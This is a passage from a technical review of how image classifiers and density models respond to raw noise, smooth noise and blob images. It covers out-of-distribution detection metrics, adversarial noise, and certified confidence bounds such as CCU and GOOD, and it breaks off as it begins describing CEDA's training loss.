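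Batch normalisation seems to make networks use more fine detail. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a network with batch normalisation picked up more information from both low and high frequencies than one without it. They suggest that normalisation makes weak high-frequency signals comparable in size to the rest.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered images that four attack methods had altered to fool a network. The low and middle frequencies of these images were enough to reduce the accuracy of three transformers tested on CIFAR-10, but not that of convolutional networks. Training also affects which frequencies disturb a network. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changed the order in which a DINOv2 model learned from different frequencies. Compared with the usual training, this lowered the error rate in much of the heat map, especially at low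 to middle frequencies, but raised it in part of the middle-to-high range.

### Texture, shape and noise

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a boat shape with the texture of chairs. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified these images by texture more often than by shape, whereas people did the opposite. If a network can classify an image by texture alone, it might give a confident answer to raw noise, which has texture but no shape.

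Two papers raise good objections to that step. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images also included colours and pieces of outline and was spatially dominant, so the networks may have followed it without any built-in preference for texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test shows which cue networks follow when shape and texture conflict, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on either.

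Noise has neither a familiar shape nor a familiar texture. Zebra stripes and cat fur have particular arrangements that random pixels lack. Even if a network relies more on zebra texture than on a horse's outline, there is no obvious reason for it to be confident about noise.

### Does noise at a useful frequency raise confidence?

The frequency studies count errors on photographs, so they do not establish that noise at the frequencies a network depends on will make it confident. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a confidence of 0.90 for cat. One kind of noise hides the cat, and the network then gives 0.15 for dog and 0.12 for cat. Another kind resembles dog fur, and the network gives 0.90 for dog. Each kind adds one error, but only the second is likely to cause high confidence when shown without a photograph.

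A matching spectrum isn't enough to produce the same response either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on photographs with added random noise whose average spectrum matched that of artificial fog. The network became less sensitive to individual low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% on the thickest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% on the thinnest. Evidently the arrangement of the frequencies also mattered, since it differs between fog and fog-like noise.

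Optimised images are the best evidence that useful frequencies can raise a class score on their own. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes images optimised to maximise a vision transformer's class score. These images contained much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, an effect not seen with the older networks LeNet and VGG. So some high-frequency patterns strongly raise scores in a modern network. But the search selects them from an enormous number of possibilities, and random noise would hardly ever contain them at full strength.

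You could test the conclusion directly by making the same heat map with each striped pattern added to plain mid-grey instead of a photograph, and recording the network's confidence. Repeating this with random noise limited to one octave at a time would show whether the arrangement matters. If dependence on a frequency leads to confidence, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network should be more confident on fine noise than on coarse noise, and the difference should shrink or reverse in the specially trained networks.

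### When predictions drift towards caution

By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that networks' predictions drift towards a constant, cautious answer on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this on eight image and text datasets, training each network five times. They measured how unfamiliar the inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' predictions usually were to the constant answer.

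The researchers traced the effect through the layers of a small MNIST network and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Signals from familiar images lay largely in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond most. Signals from rotated or noisy images fitted these directions less well, so they shrank from layer to layer. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's built-in constants alone produced an output close to the constant answer. The trends were similar in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

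This explains how raw noise can cause a strong response in the first layer and still have a small feature norm at the end. Smaller features reduce the differences between class scores. If the features shrink by half and the constants favour no class, those differences halve too. If the other classes are equally likely, a confidence of 0.90 then falls to 0.50 with ten classes and to 0.09 with a thousand (author's calculation).

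Kang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for very deep and wide ReLU networks without bias terms in the hidden layers. Each layer has a single direction, and a signal must lie at least partly along it to keep the final output large. The proof concerns an idealised two-class network, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't predict how confident a real classifier will be on noise.

Their exceptions are especially relevant to smoothing. One network estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, along with its own uncertainty. Blurring the faces with a Gaussian filter reduced the internal signal and moved the predictions towards the constant answer. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, increased the signal and moved the predictions away from that answer. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces, which the researchers suggest was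 because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This network treated pixel-level noise, but not blur, as evidence. A network that had learned to associate smooth surfaces with one of its answers might do the reverse.

Images altered to fool an MNIST network were another exception, and they too produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits. Similarly, when Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly on smooth noise, small, deliberately chosen changes to the noise still produced high confidence. Low average confidence on random noise therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence on every nearby image.

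A network's confidence is more likely to drift down when noise has ordinary contrast and its patterns match few of the directions that the later layers use. High confidence is more likely when the noise contains something the network uses as evidence for a class. Very large pixel values can also cause high confidence, as the ReLU theorem shows, because they can outweigh a poor match.

The network's response to raw noise should depend mainly on whether it associates fine grain with a class, and should be the same for most raw noise images. Its response to smooth noise should depend more on the individual image. A CIFAR-10 network might confidently classify a pale blue gradient as an airplane, because the gradient resembles the sky behind many aeroplanes, but be unsure about a mixture of green and purple clouds (author's inference). If so, the confident predictions on smooth noise should cluster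 in classes that often have plain backgrounds, and should depend on the colour of the largest clouds.

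## What classifiers report on raw noise, smooth noise and blobs

Classifiers with standard training are often confident on noise, and the kind of noise that misleads them most varies by network. The figures below come from networks published between 2018 and 2023. The figures for small images are outdated but still useful because they cover several kinds of noise.

### Smooth noise on small images

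Hein and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and larger ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested each network on fresh smooth noise made with their own recipe. FPR95 in this table is the share of noise images that the detector wrongly accepts.

| Training data | MMC on its own test images | MMC on smooth noise | Best possible MMC on noise | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
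| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.943 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.010 | 0.672 | 92.8% |

None of the four networks comes close to spreading its probability evenly. For CIFAR-10, the average confidence of 0.825 means that at least 65% of the images got a confidence above 0.5 (author's calculation). If a share $p$ of the images had a confidence above 0.5, the average could be at most $p + 0.5(1-p)$, which reaches 0.825 only if $p$ is at least 0.65.

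The CIFAR-10 network must have been overconfident on both halves of the noise set, the uniform noise and the shuffled photographs, which keep a photograph's colours. Even if it had been completely certain about every image in one half, its confidence on the other half would still have averaged 0.65 (author's calculation).

The CIFAR-100 network has a lower MMC on noise than the CIFAR-10 network but is worse at detecting it. It misclassifies 32% of its test photographs and has low confidence on many more, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the photographs has to be low, and nearly all the noise passes it too. By contrast, the SVHN network's confidence on noise averages 0.72, but its confidence on house numbers is so high that most of the noise still scores lower.

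These figures may even be favourable to ordinary training. Hein and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in all their networks because it is known to reduce overconfidence.

The experiment can't show the effect of blurring because it didn't include unblurred noise. The scaling experiment with the same networks provides only weak evidence. Before scaling, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence was below 99.9% on at least half of the uniform noise images, but it could still have been 99%. A comparison with Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier can't isolate the effect of blurring either. That classifier averaged 91% confidence on raw Gaussian noise, against 46% for the network tested on smooth noise here, but the two networks differ in design and training, and either could account for the difference.

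### Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise and blobs

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each of five classifiers on three kinds of artificial image. They used Wide ResNets, a broader version of the ResNet, for the four sets of small images. One of these sets is Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes at 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers used a pretrained ResNet-18 for Places365, a collection of scene photographs with 365 classes.

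Each cell of the table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, with softmax confidence as the detection score. FPR95 here is the share of real photographs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the noise, so it cannot be compared with the last column of the previous table.

| Training data | Gaussian | Rademacher | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.4% / 0.982 | 4.4% / 0.986 (values 0 and 1) | 3.7% / 0.989 |
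| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% / 0.947 | 47.6% / 0.799 | 16.2% / 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% / 0.647 | 39.0% / 0.794 | 58.0% / 0.753 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.6% / 0.337 | 51.7% / 0.620 | 79.4% / 0.482 |
| Places365 | 37.1% / 0.722 | 60.4% / 0.477 | 73.7% / 0.419 |

The hardest probe, as measured by FPR95, varies by classifier. It is Gaussian noise for the SVHN classifier, Rademacher noise for the CIFAR-10 classifier and blobs for the other three. A researcher who tested only on Gaussian noise would rate the CIFAR-10 classifier as fairly safe and miss its weakness on Rademacher noise.

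In four cells AUROC is below 0.5, so the network tends to assign higher confidence to noise than to photographs of classes it was trained on. The lowest value is 0.337, for Tiny ImageNet with Gaussian noise. There, a randomly chosen noise image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen photograph about two times in three.

The smooth noise of Hein and colleagues isn't clearly harder or easier than these probes. Its AUROC is between those of Rademacher noise and blobs on CIFAR-10 (0.827), between those of Gaussian noise and blobs on CIFAR-100 (0.672), and below all three on SVHN. This order means little because the networks also differ. On Gaussian noise alone, the CIFAR-100 networks of Liang and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues differ by about 0.2 in AUROC.

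The averages reported by Hendrycks and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their paper includes four CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ in architecture or training code. The FPR95 of softmax confidence, averaged over all eight of their OOD sets, including photographs, ranges from 28.4% to 49.3% across the four.

The contrast of these probes is also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues standardised the photographs by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, but they don't specify whether they did the same to the noise. If the network received values of −1 and 1 directly, they would correspond to pixel values of about 0.22 and 0.72 on CIFAR-10 rather than 0 and 1. The black background of a blob image, with a value of 0, would then be equivalent to average grey (author's calculation).

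Classifiers might be confident on noise partly because softmax probabilities must add up to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a separate probability for each class, all of which can be low at once. Its average AUROC over the OOD sets was 0.888, against 0.893 for the softmax classifier, so removing the constraint did not help on average.

### How much confidence varies within a probe

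For CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise is the hardest probe by AUROC and blobs are the hardest by FPR95. The rankings differ because the classifier's confidence varies more across blob images than across Gaussian noise images.

For any noise image, let $q$ be the share of real photographs that get a lower confidence. AUROC is 1 minus the average of $q$ over all noise images. FPR95, with OOD images as positive, is the $q$ of a noise image that ranks above 95% of the others. Adding the two and subtracting 1 therefore gives

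$$\text{FPR95} + \text{AUROC} - 1 = q_{95} - \bar q$$

This is the gap, in percentage points, between a high-ranking noise image and the average one. It is zero if every noise image gets the same confidence, and 45 if the noise images are spread evenly over the ranking of photographs. The author calculated the gaps in the table from the published figures.

| Training data | Gaussian | Rademacher | Blobs |
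|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 28 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19 | 18 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 14 | 28 |
| Places365 | 9 | 8 | 16 |

For three of the four classifiers, the gap is smaller for both kinds of raw noise than for blobs. This fits the argument that raw noise images produce nearly the same features and therefore nearly the same confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, the average Gaussian noise image outranks 66% of the photographs, and one near the top outranks only 73%. Testing a few dozen such images would have given almost the same result as testing thousands.

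Rademacher noise on CIFAR-10 is the exception, perhaps partly because the gap measures ranks rather than confidence. A CIFAR-10 classifier is nearly certain about most photographs, so their confidence scores cluster just below 1. A small rise in a noise image's confidence, such as from 0.95 to 0.99, can therefore move it above a large share of the photographs.

The crowding also causes a numerical problem. Computers commonly store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent values between about 0.99999994 and 1. If one score in a ten-class network leads the others by about 19.5 or more, the stored confidence is exactly 1, and the detector can't rank the image against others with the same value (author's calculation). Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use a conservative version of AUROC for such ties.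 If 20% of photographs and 30% of noise images have a stored confidence of 1, then 6% of photograph-noise pairs are tied, and AUROC changes by 0.06 depending on whether ties count for or against the detector (author's calculation).

### Larger images with and without smoothing

The NINCO unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues include raw and smoothed versions of the same kind of noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The table gives the percentage that each of three ImageNet classifiers accepted, with softmax confidence as the score.

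| Network | Kind of noise | Raw | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M, pretrained | Permuted pixels | 14.2 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B, not pretrained | Permuted pixels | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | Uniform noise | 0.0 | 20.5 |

The larger version of ImageNet used for pretraining has about 21,000 classes. ViT-B is a vision transformer of medium size.

Smoothing nearly quadruples EfficientNetV2's error rate on permuted pixels and cuts ViT-B's to an eighth. Each change is about 38 percentage points, far too large to be chance. The average error rate of the two networks is almost the same for raw images (29.0%) and smoothed ones (28.9%), so reporting only the average could hide both effects (author's calculation).

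The permuted-pixel pairs also differ in contrast, because the smoothed images are not contrast-stretched. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each channel, shuffling and blurring reduce it to about 0.07 at σ = 1 and 0.009 at σ = 8, the latter being about two of the 256 brightness levels (author's calculation). Most of these images look like faint, soft grain on a plain colour.

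Plain colour alone doesn't explain EfficientNetV2's result, because the network accepts 52.2% of the smoothed permuted images but only 0.5% of the single-colour ones. It also accepts only 10.2% of smooth noise, which has large clouds and strong contrast. The remaining explanations are the faint grain, the muted colours of real photographs, or both. The network may be classifying the images as textures such as velvet or wool, ImageNet classes whose close-up photographs can look similar, but this is a guess until someone checks which classes it chose.

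DeiT3's result is easier to interpret. The network accepted 0% of the raw uniform noise images and 20.5% of the smooth ones. Contrast is unlikely to explain the rise, because DeiT3 accepted more smooth images as their contrast rose, yet smooth noise has no more contrast than raw uniform noise, even after its stretch. The large clouds are a more likely reason. A test with uniform noise alone would have missed the problem. DeiT3 made no errors on 400 uniform noise images, so its true error rate on them is probably below 0.75% (author's calculation).

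Testing only on smoothed images can also be misleading. ViT-B would pass such a test, with an error rate of 5.5% on smoothed permuted images, but it accepts nearly half of the raw ones.

BiT-s, a convolutional network trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, accepts 89.0% of blob images, one of the most extreme results. This is its worst result on the 17 tests, eight of which it fails. These blobs are much finer relative to the image than those used with CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show that large, object-like silhouettes would also mislead BiT-s.

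The section on contrast gives results for seven networks on smooth color, smooth noise and smooth noise+, and six of them fail at least one of these three tests. Several are close to the limit, however, and 400 images are too few to tell reliably which side of it they fall on. A detector with a true error rate of 8% would fail a test about 6% of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 12% would pass about 12% of the time (author's calculation). The Swin transformer passes on smooth noise with 10.0% and fails on smooth noise+ with 10.8%, a difference of only three images.

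### Scores based on internal features

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors that use scores based on a network's features instead of softmax confidence, and these scores can respond to noise quite differently.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, so nine numbers determine it in a ten-class network. The Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 have 128 features, which leaves 119 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting confidence (author's calculation). Noise can produce features unlike those of any photograph and still get high confidence if the difference lies in those directions.

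The Mahalanobis distance takes every direction into account. From the training images, the method computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary within the classes. The OOD score of an image with features $z$ is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$\min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. This should help with raw noise that has unusual features.

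The method's weakness is that it flags images only for being too far from the class averages. With 768 features, the squared distance from a training image to its own class average is 768 on average, because each direction contributes 1, so real photographs are never very close to the average. An image with almost no content might produce features near the middle of all the classes, at a squared distance of, for example, 500 from the nearest one. It would then look more normal than a typical photograph, even though it belongs to no class (author's derivation). This could be why the pretrained ConvNeXt's Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain grey image. To fix this, *Mahalanobis++* divides each feature vector by its length, so that an image can't pass merely because its features are small.

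ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and class scores. It first finds the directions in which the features of training images vary most. The part of an image's features outside those directions is the residual $r$. ViM turns the length of the residual into the score of an imaginary extra class and includes it in the softmax:

$$\text{ViM} = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r \rVert}}{e^{\alpha \lVert r \rVert} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{o_k}}$$

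The constant $\alpha$ makes the extra score about as large as the highest class score on typical training images. A high ViM value means the image is probably OOD.

Small features make an image look less like the training data when measured by softmax confidence, but more like it when measured by ViM. Suppose an image has a score of 15 for one of 1,000 classes, 0 for the others and 15 for the extra class. The next table shows the effect of shrinking all the features in proportion when the network's constants are zero (author's calculation).

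| Size of features | Softmax confidence | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Zero | 0.001 | 0.001 |

As the features shrink, confidence and the ViM value both fall, which makes a softmax detector more likely to reject the image but a ViM detector more likely to accept it. Softmax confidence should therefore be better at detecting very smooth noise with little contrast, while ViM and the Mahalanobis distance should be better at detecting noise with large features in unusual directions. A detector built on the same network may pass every noise test with one score and fail several with another.

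### Why density models favour smooth images

A density model learns how probable each possible image is under its training data, without using classes. It gives raw noise a very low probability, as it should, but can give a smooth noise image a higher probability than a real photograph.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the model treats the strength of each spatial frequency as an independent bell curve, with variances $\lambda_f$ that follow the $1/f^2$ spectrum of photographs. If an image has power $P_f$ at some frequency, its average negative log-likelihood there is

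$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln 2\pi\lambda_f + \frac{P_f}{\lambda_f}\right)$$

A lower value means a more probable image. The first term is the same for every image, so only the ratio $P_f/\lambda_f$ matters. For photographs the ratio averages 1. Raw noise has far more fine detail than photographs, so its ratio is large at high frequencies. Smooth noise has almost no fine detail, so its ratio is nearly zero there. Smooth noise also has too much power at some low frequencies, which raises the value, but about three quarters of the components in a 32-pixel image are above 8 cycles per width, so the low ratios at high frequencies have a larger effect.

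The author calculated the averages for one channel of a 32-by-32 image, with frequencies from 1 to 16 cycles per image width. All the images except the flat grey one have the same variance.

| Image | Average ratio | Bits per component, compared with a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Raw noise | 2.79 | +1.29 |
| $1/f^2$ photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth noise, σ = 1 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Smooth noise, σ = 2.5 | 0.09 | −0.66 |
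| Flat grey | 0 | −0.72 |

Each increase in smoothness makes an image more probable under the model, and the most probable image is flat grey. Over the roughly 800 components of one channel, smooth noise at σ = 2.5 has a probability density more than $10^{150}$ times that of a typical photograph. Samples from the model still almost always have fine detail, because photographs with some fine detail, though individually less probable, far outnumber nearly smooth images.

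In *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez, Gómez and colleagues (2020) used trained density models to compute the likelihood of progressively smoother noise images. They divided uniform noise images into square blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. The blocks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, so the images ranged from raw noise to a single flat colour. Likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. They concluded that these models assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, and proposed correcting the likelihood score with the size of the image file after lossless compression.

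In their series, contrast falls as smoothness increases. Averaging blocks 8 pixels wide reduces the standard deviation of uniform noise from 0.289 to 0.036 (author's calculation), and the contrast is not stretched afterwards to restore it. In the simple model above, lower contrast also raises the likelihood, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from that of contrast. The model does predict that the effect would remain if the contrast were restored.

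Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on CIFAR-10. It separated Gaussian noise from photographs perfectly and reached an AUROC of 0.932 on blobs. Its AUROC on Rademacher noise was only 0.442, so it assigned this noise slightly higher probability than real photographs. They did not test smooth noise, but the model's AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN, a set of house-number images with mostly plain backgrounds, fits a tendency to assign higher probability to simple images.

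Rademacher noise probably has a high likelihood because each value can take only two levels. Smoothness can't explain it, since the noise is as rough as an image can be. A value in uniform noise can be any of 256 levels, and no model can predict it with fewer than 8 bits on average. A value in Rademacher noise takes only about 1 bit if the model puts most of its probability on the two extreme levels. PixelCNN++ needs about 2.9 bits per value for CIFAR-10 photographs, so it could predict Rademacher noise quite poorly and still assign it as high a likelihood as a photograph (author's inference). Blob images are mostly black, which is easy to predict, but their outlines and independent colour channels are harder.

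PixelCNN++ also gives almost all Rademacher images the same score. The gap between a high-ranking image and an average one is only about 6 percentage points, compared with 10 for blobs (author's calculation). A narrow gap is expected if the score is the sum of thousands of independent coin tosses.

### Models that connect images with text

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To use it as a classifier, you write a short caption for each class, and the model compares the image with every caption. Each comparison gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, which is multiplied by about 100 to get the class score that goes into the usual softmax.

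The large multiplier makes CLIP's confidence sensitive to small differences. With ten captions, confidence reaches 0.9 when one caption's similarity is only 0.044 higher than the rest, and with a thousand captions the required lead is 0.091 (author's calculation). To catch a noise image that fits every caption badly, you can also look at the similarities themselves, or add captions such as "random noise" and "a blurred pattern of colours". Adding captions changes the task, because noise then belongs to one of the classes.

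A vision-language model that answers in sentences can correctly reply that an image shows coloured static. MMC and AUROC don't apply directly to such replies, but a simple alternative is to count how many descriptions mention an object that isn't there.

The wording of the question would matter in such a test, because "What animal is this?" suggests that there is an animal, while "Describe this image" doesn't. Asking both questions about the same raw noise, smooth noise and blob images would show whether mistakes come from the image or from the question. Plain grey images would be a useful control, since noise can't be the reason a model describes an animal in them.

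## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose a classifier gives thousands of smooth noise images a confidence close to the even share. People usually conclude that it will also be cautious with unfamiliar images in use. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The test images show none of the classifier's classes.
2. Low confidence is the right response to them.
3. A pass on random samples also covers similar images that nobody tested.
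4. A pass still counts if the network trained on images from the same recipe.
5. Results on noise predict results on unfamiliar photographs.
6. Images like these occur in use.

A failure shows that the classifier's high confidence on these images is a mistake, whatever it does with other images. This conclusion assumes only that the images show no class and that low confidence is the right response to them.

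### Sky-like gradients and object-like blobs

In their NINCO paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD if it contains no object from the training classes, even in the background. By that rule, a photograph of empty sky is OOD, and so is a pale blue gradient that resembles the sky behind an airplane. NINCO includes an OOD class of 68 sky photographs, and a softmax detector using a pretrained vision transformer wrongly accepts 22% of them.

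Blob images are a harder case because people can recognise some objects from a silhouette alone. Among thousands of blobs, a few might look like a bird or a boat.

Chance resemblance is most likely in very smooth images because they have few independent parts. A greyscale image the size of an MNIST digit, 28 pixels wide, has about 10 independent patches at σ = 2.5. If each patch is either light or dark, there are about 1,000 possible layouts, so a soft vertical bar should appear about once in a thousand images. At σ = 1 there are 62 patches and more than $10^{18}$ layouts (author's calculation). A soft bar is at best a badly blurred 1, because the filter removes the sharp edges of a pen stroke. Hein and colleagues saw nothing resembling a digit in their MNIST noise examples.

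A few accidental resemblances wouldn't change the results much. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on smooth noise was 0.825. If the right confidence is 1 for a noise image that happens to show a class and 0.1 for any other, that average would be right only if 81% of the noise images showed a class (author's calculation).

Photographs used as out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are much more likely than noise or blob images to show a class the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked samples from photograph collections used as OOD tests for ImageNet. An ImageNet class appeared in 59.5% of the images they could judge from a widely used subset of Places, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes on Species were images that did contain an ImageNet object.

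### Why low confidence counts as correct

Softmax probabilities are calculated as if the image must belong to one of the classes. If a pale blue gradient did have to belong to one of the ten, 90% for airplane might be quite reasonable, since photographs in the other nine classes contain less sky. The network's mistake would then be treating the gradient as a member of any class.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, drop the assumption. They treat every image $x$ as coming either from the classes ("in") or from elsewhere ("out"), and give all $K$ classes equal probability in the second case:

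$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + p(\text{out} \mid x)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

If the gradient has a 99% chance of coming from elsewhere, the confidence of 0.90 for airplane falls to 0.108. If the chance is 50%, the confidence falls to 0.50 (author's calculation). The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

If OOD images are rare in practice, a classifier should need stronger evidence to treat an image as OOD, but this hardly matters for clear cases. Suppose one image in a thousand is OOD, and a particular noise image is a million times more probable among OOD images than among photographs of the classes. The chance that it is OOD is then still 99.9% (author's calculation). Rarity matters much more for an unfamiliar photograph that closely resembles a class.

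Caution can also lower a classifier's confidence on real photographs. Meinke and Hein built a CIFAR-10 classifier on this formula, and it gave 529 of the 10,000 test photographs a confidence below 0.11, close to the 0.10 of an even spread across the ten classes. If another system already ensures that every image shows one of the classes, low confidence on noise has no benefit to offset this drawback.

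### Images near the tested ones

If 10,000 random noise images all get low confidence, probably less than 0.03% of such noise would get high confidence (author's calculation). This estimate applies only to noise drawn at random. Hein and colleagues also searched for the worst case near each smooth noise image by changing the pixels in small steps that raised the network's confidence, while keeping every value within 0.3 of its original value. They call the result adversarial noise.

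The table gives the MMC on adversarial noise for three kinds of training. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) trains the network to spread its probability evenly on smooth noise images. ACET does the same, but on the image near each noise image where a shorter search finds the network most confident.

| Training data | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET | Even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
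| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

All four CEDA networks had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) on smooth noise equal to an even split among the classes. But a search close to those noise images found others on which three of the four networks were wrongly confident. ACET removes nearly all of these mistakes without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs, but its training requires a 40-step search for each noise image.

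A change of 0.3 is large for images described as "close". Smooth noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 after the contrast stretch, so two unrelated smooth noise images of 32 by 32 pixels are typically about 11 apart in Euclidean distance. Changing every value by 0.3 moves an image by 16.6 (author's calculation), so the search could move an image further than the typical distance between two unrelated ones.

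However, much smaller changes are enough. Bitterwolf and colleagues' 2020 paper on certified detection allowed changes of only 0.01 for CIFAR-10, which are hardly visible. An ordinary network's AUROC still fell from 0.908 to 0.564 on uniform noise and from 0.905 to 0.188 on smooth noise. Before the search, the network separated both kinds of noise from photographs about equally well, but smooth noise was far easier to turn into a confident mistake.

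Random samples are the better guide to how a network will handle accidental inputs, such as images from a worn sensor, because nobody has chosen those inputs to mislead it. Results from a search for the most misleading inputs are more relevant to attacks, because an attacker can run the same kind of search.

Whether a network passes also depends on what changes the search allows. Meinke and Hein trained ACET networks on uniform noise with changes of up to 0.3 per value. They then searched neighbourhoods of a different shape, which allowed larger changes in directions where photographs vary a lot. For 64.5% of the noise images on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100, the search found a confidence above the median for real test photographs. They attribute this to the very small overlap between the neighbourhoods used in training and testing.

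### Guaranteed bounds on confidence

A search that finds no confident mistake may have missed one. This is a serious risk with noise, because a network's output can be completely flat around an OOD image, leaving the search no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some networks looked much more robust than they were until the search also included images that had misled other networks.

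Meinke and Hein's method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), calculates a limit instead. It adds two density models to the classifier, one for images of the classes and one for all other images. Each is a mixture of 100 bell curves. If the first density is at most $b$ times the second everywhere in a neighbourhood, and the method gives both sources equal weight, no class can have a probability there above

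$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K b}{1 + b}$$

To keep confidence below 0.11 with ten classes, the OOD density must be at least 89 times the in-distribution density throughout the neighbourhood. With a hundred classes and a limit of 0.011, it must be at least 989 times as high (author's calculation). The bell curves for OOD images are wider than those for in-distribution images, so their density falls more slowly with distance. Far from the training data, the bound on confidence therefore approaches an even share among the classes, which solves the problem described by the ReLU theorem.

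Meinke and Hein calculated such neighbourhoods around 200 uniform noise images for each of five datasets. No neighbourhood contained a training or test image. Their search of these neighbourhoods found no confident mistakes by CCU, but it found some by each of the nine other methods on at least one dataset.

That guarantee is easier to get for raw noise than for smooth noise (author's inference). CCU's distance measure gives more weight to directions in which photographs vary little, such as pixel-level detail. Raw noise lies far from the photographs because it is full of such detail. Smooth noise has almost none, so it lies near the middle of the photographs, where the narrower bell curves for the classes can have the higher density. The later experiments with changes of 0.01 fit this. After the search, CCU's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was still 1.000 on uniform noise but fell from 0.995 to 0.380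 on smooth noise.

Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) in 2020. It needs no density model. It starts with a range for every pixel value and calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −3, and its two inputs can each be anything from 0.49 to 0.51. Its weighted sum is then between −0.55 and −0.45. A ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the unit outputs 0 for all these inputs. At the last layer, the ranges limit how far one class score can exceed another. If no score in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence can't exceed 0.155 (author's calculation).

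In an ordinary network, the ranges widen so much from layer to layer that the limit is useless. GOOD therefore trains the network to lower the limit around images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web photographs. GOOD100 does this for every image, while GOOD80 does it only for the easiest 80% in each batch and lowers just the ordinary confidence on the rest. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks. The guaranteed value assumes that each noise image gets the highest confidence the limit permits.

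| Network | Accuracy | Uniform noise | Uniform noise, guaranteed | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.908 | 0 | 0.843 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.856 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.700 |

GOOD100 has the best guarantee of the three on uniform noise, but it is worse than the ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this is because some of the tiny images show CIFAR-10 classes. Guaranteeing low confidence on those images requires lowering confidence on real CIFAR-10 photographs too.

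GOOD80 and GOOD100 have much weaker guarantees for smooth noise than for uniform noise. The guaranteed AUROC for GOOD80 is 0.594 on smooth noise and 0.953 on uniform noise. For GOOD100, it is 0.668 and 0.990. A strong guarantee for uniform noise therefore does not imply a strong one for smooth noise.

### Training on the test recipe

CEDA adds a second term to the usual training loss:

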